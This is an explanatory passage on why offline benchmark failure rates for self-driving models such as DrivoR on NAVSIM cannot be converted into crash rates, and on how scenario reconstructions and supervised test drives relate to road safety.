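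Raw offline failure rates are a poor guide to how often a car will crash. In tests by Poh and colleagues, DrivoR trained on NAVSIM's original split scored zero on 2.7% of four-second scenes, or about once in every two and a half minutes of test driving. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. The systems, scenes and definitions of failure all differ, so the first figure can't be converted into a crash rate.

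A perfect offline result wouldn't establish safety either, because the rule of three also applies to recorded scenes. If a model had no failures in all 12,000 of NAVSIM's test scenes, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 4,000 scenes. At four seconds per scene, that is one failure in about 4.4 hours of driving, or about 90 miles at 20 mph.

Offline tests are more useful for finding particular failures before launch. If a detector repeatedly misses local delivery scooters, engineers can tell it needs fixing without knowing the crash rate. The tests can also help a company decide which streets to record next and which to leave out of the first service area.

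Tests built around dangerous situations are more relevant to safety than an average error over ordinary driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. A company could do the same with crash records from a new city before launching there, although these tests would miss kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

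Supervised test drives could help connect offline accuracy losses with safety on the road. Hard braking and interventions by the safety driver are much more common than injury crashes, so a company could compare them with offline losses after far fewer miles. It would still have to show that cities with more interventions during supervised driving also have more crashes when the cars drive without a safety driver.
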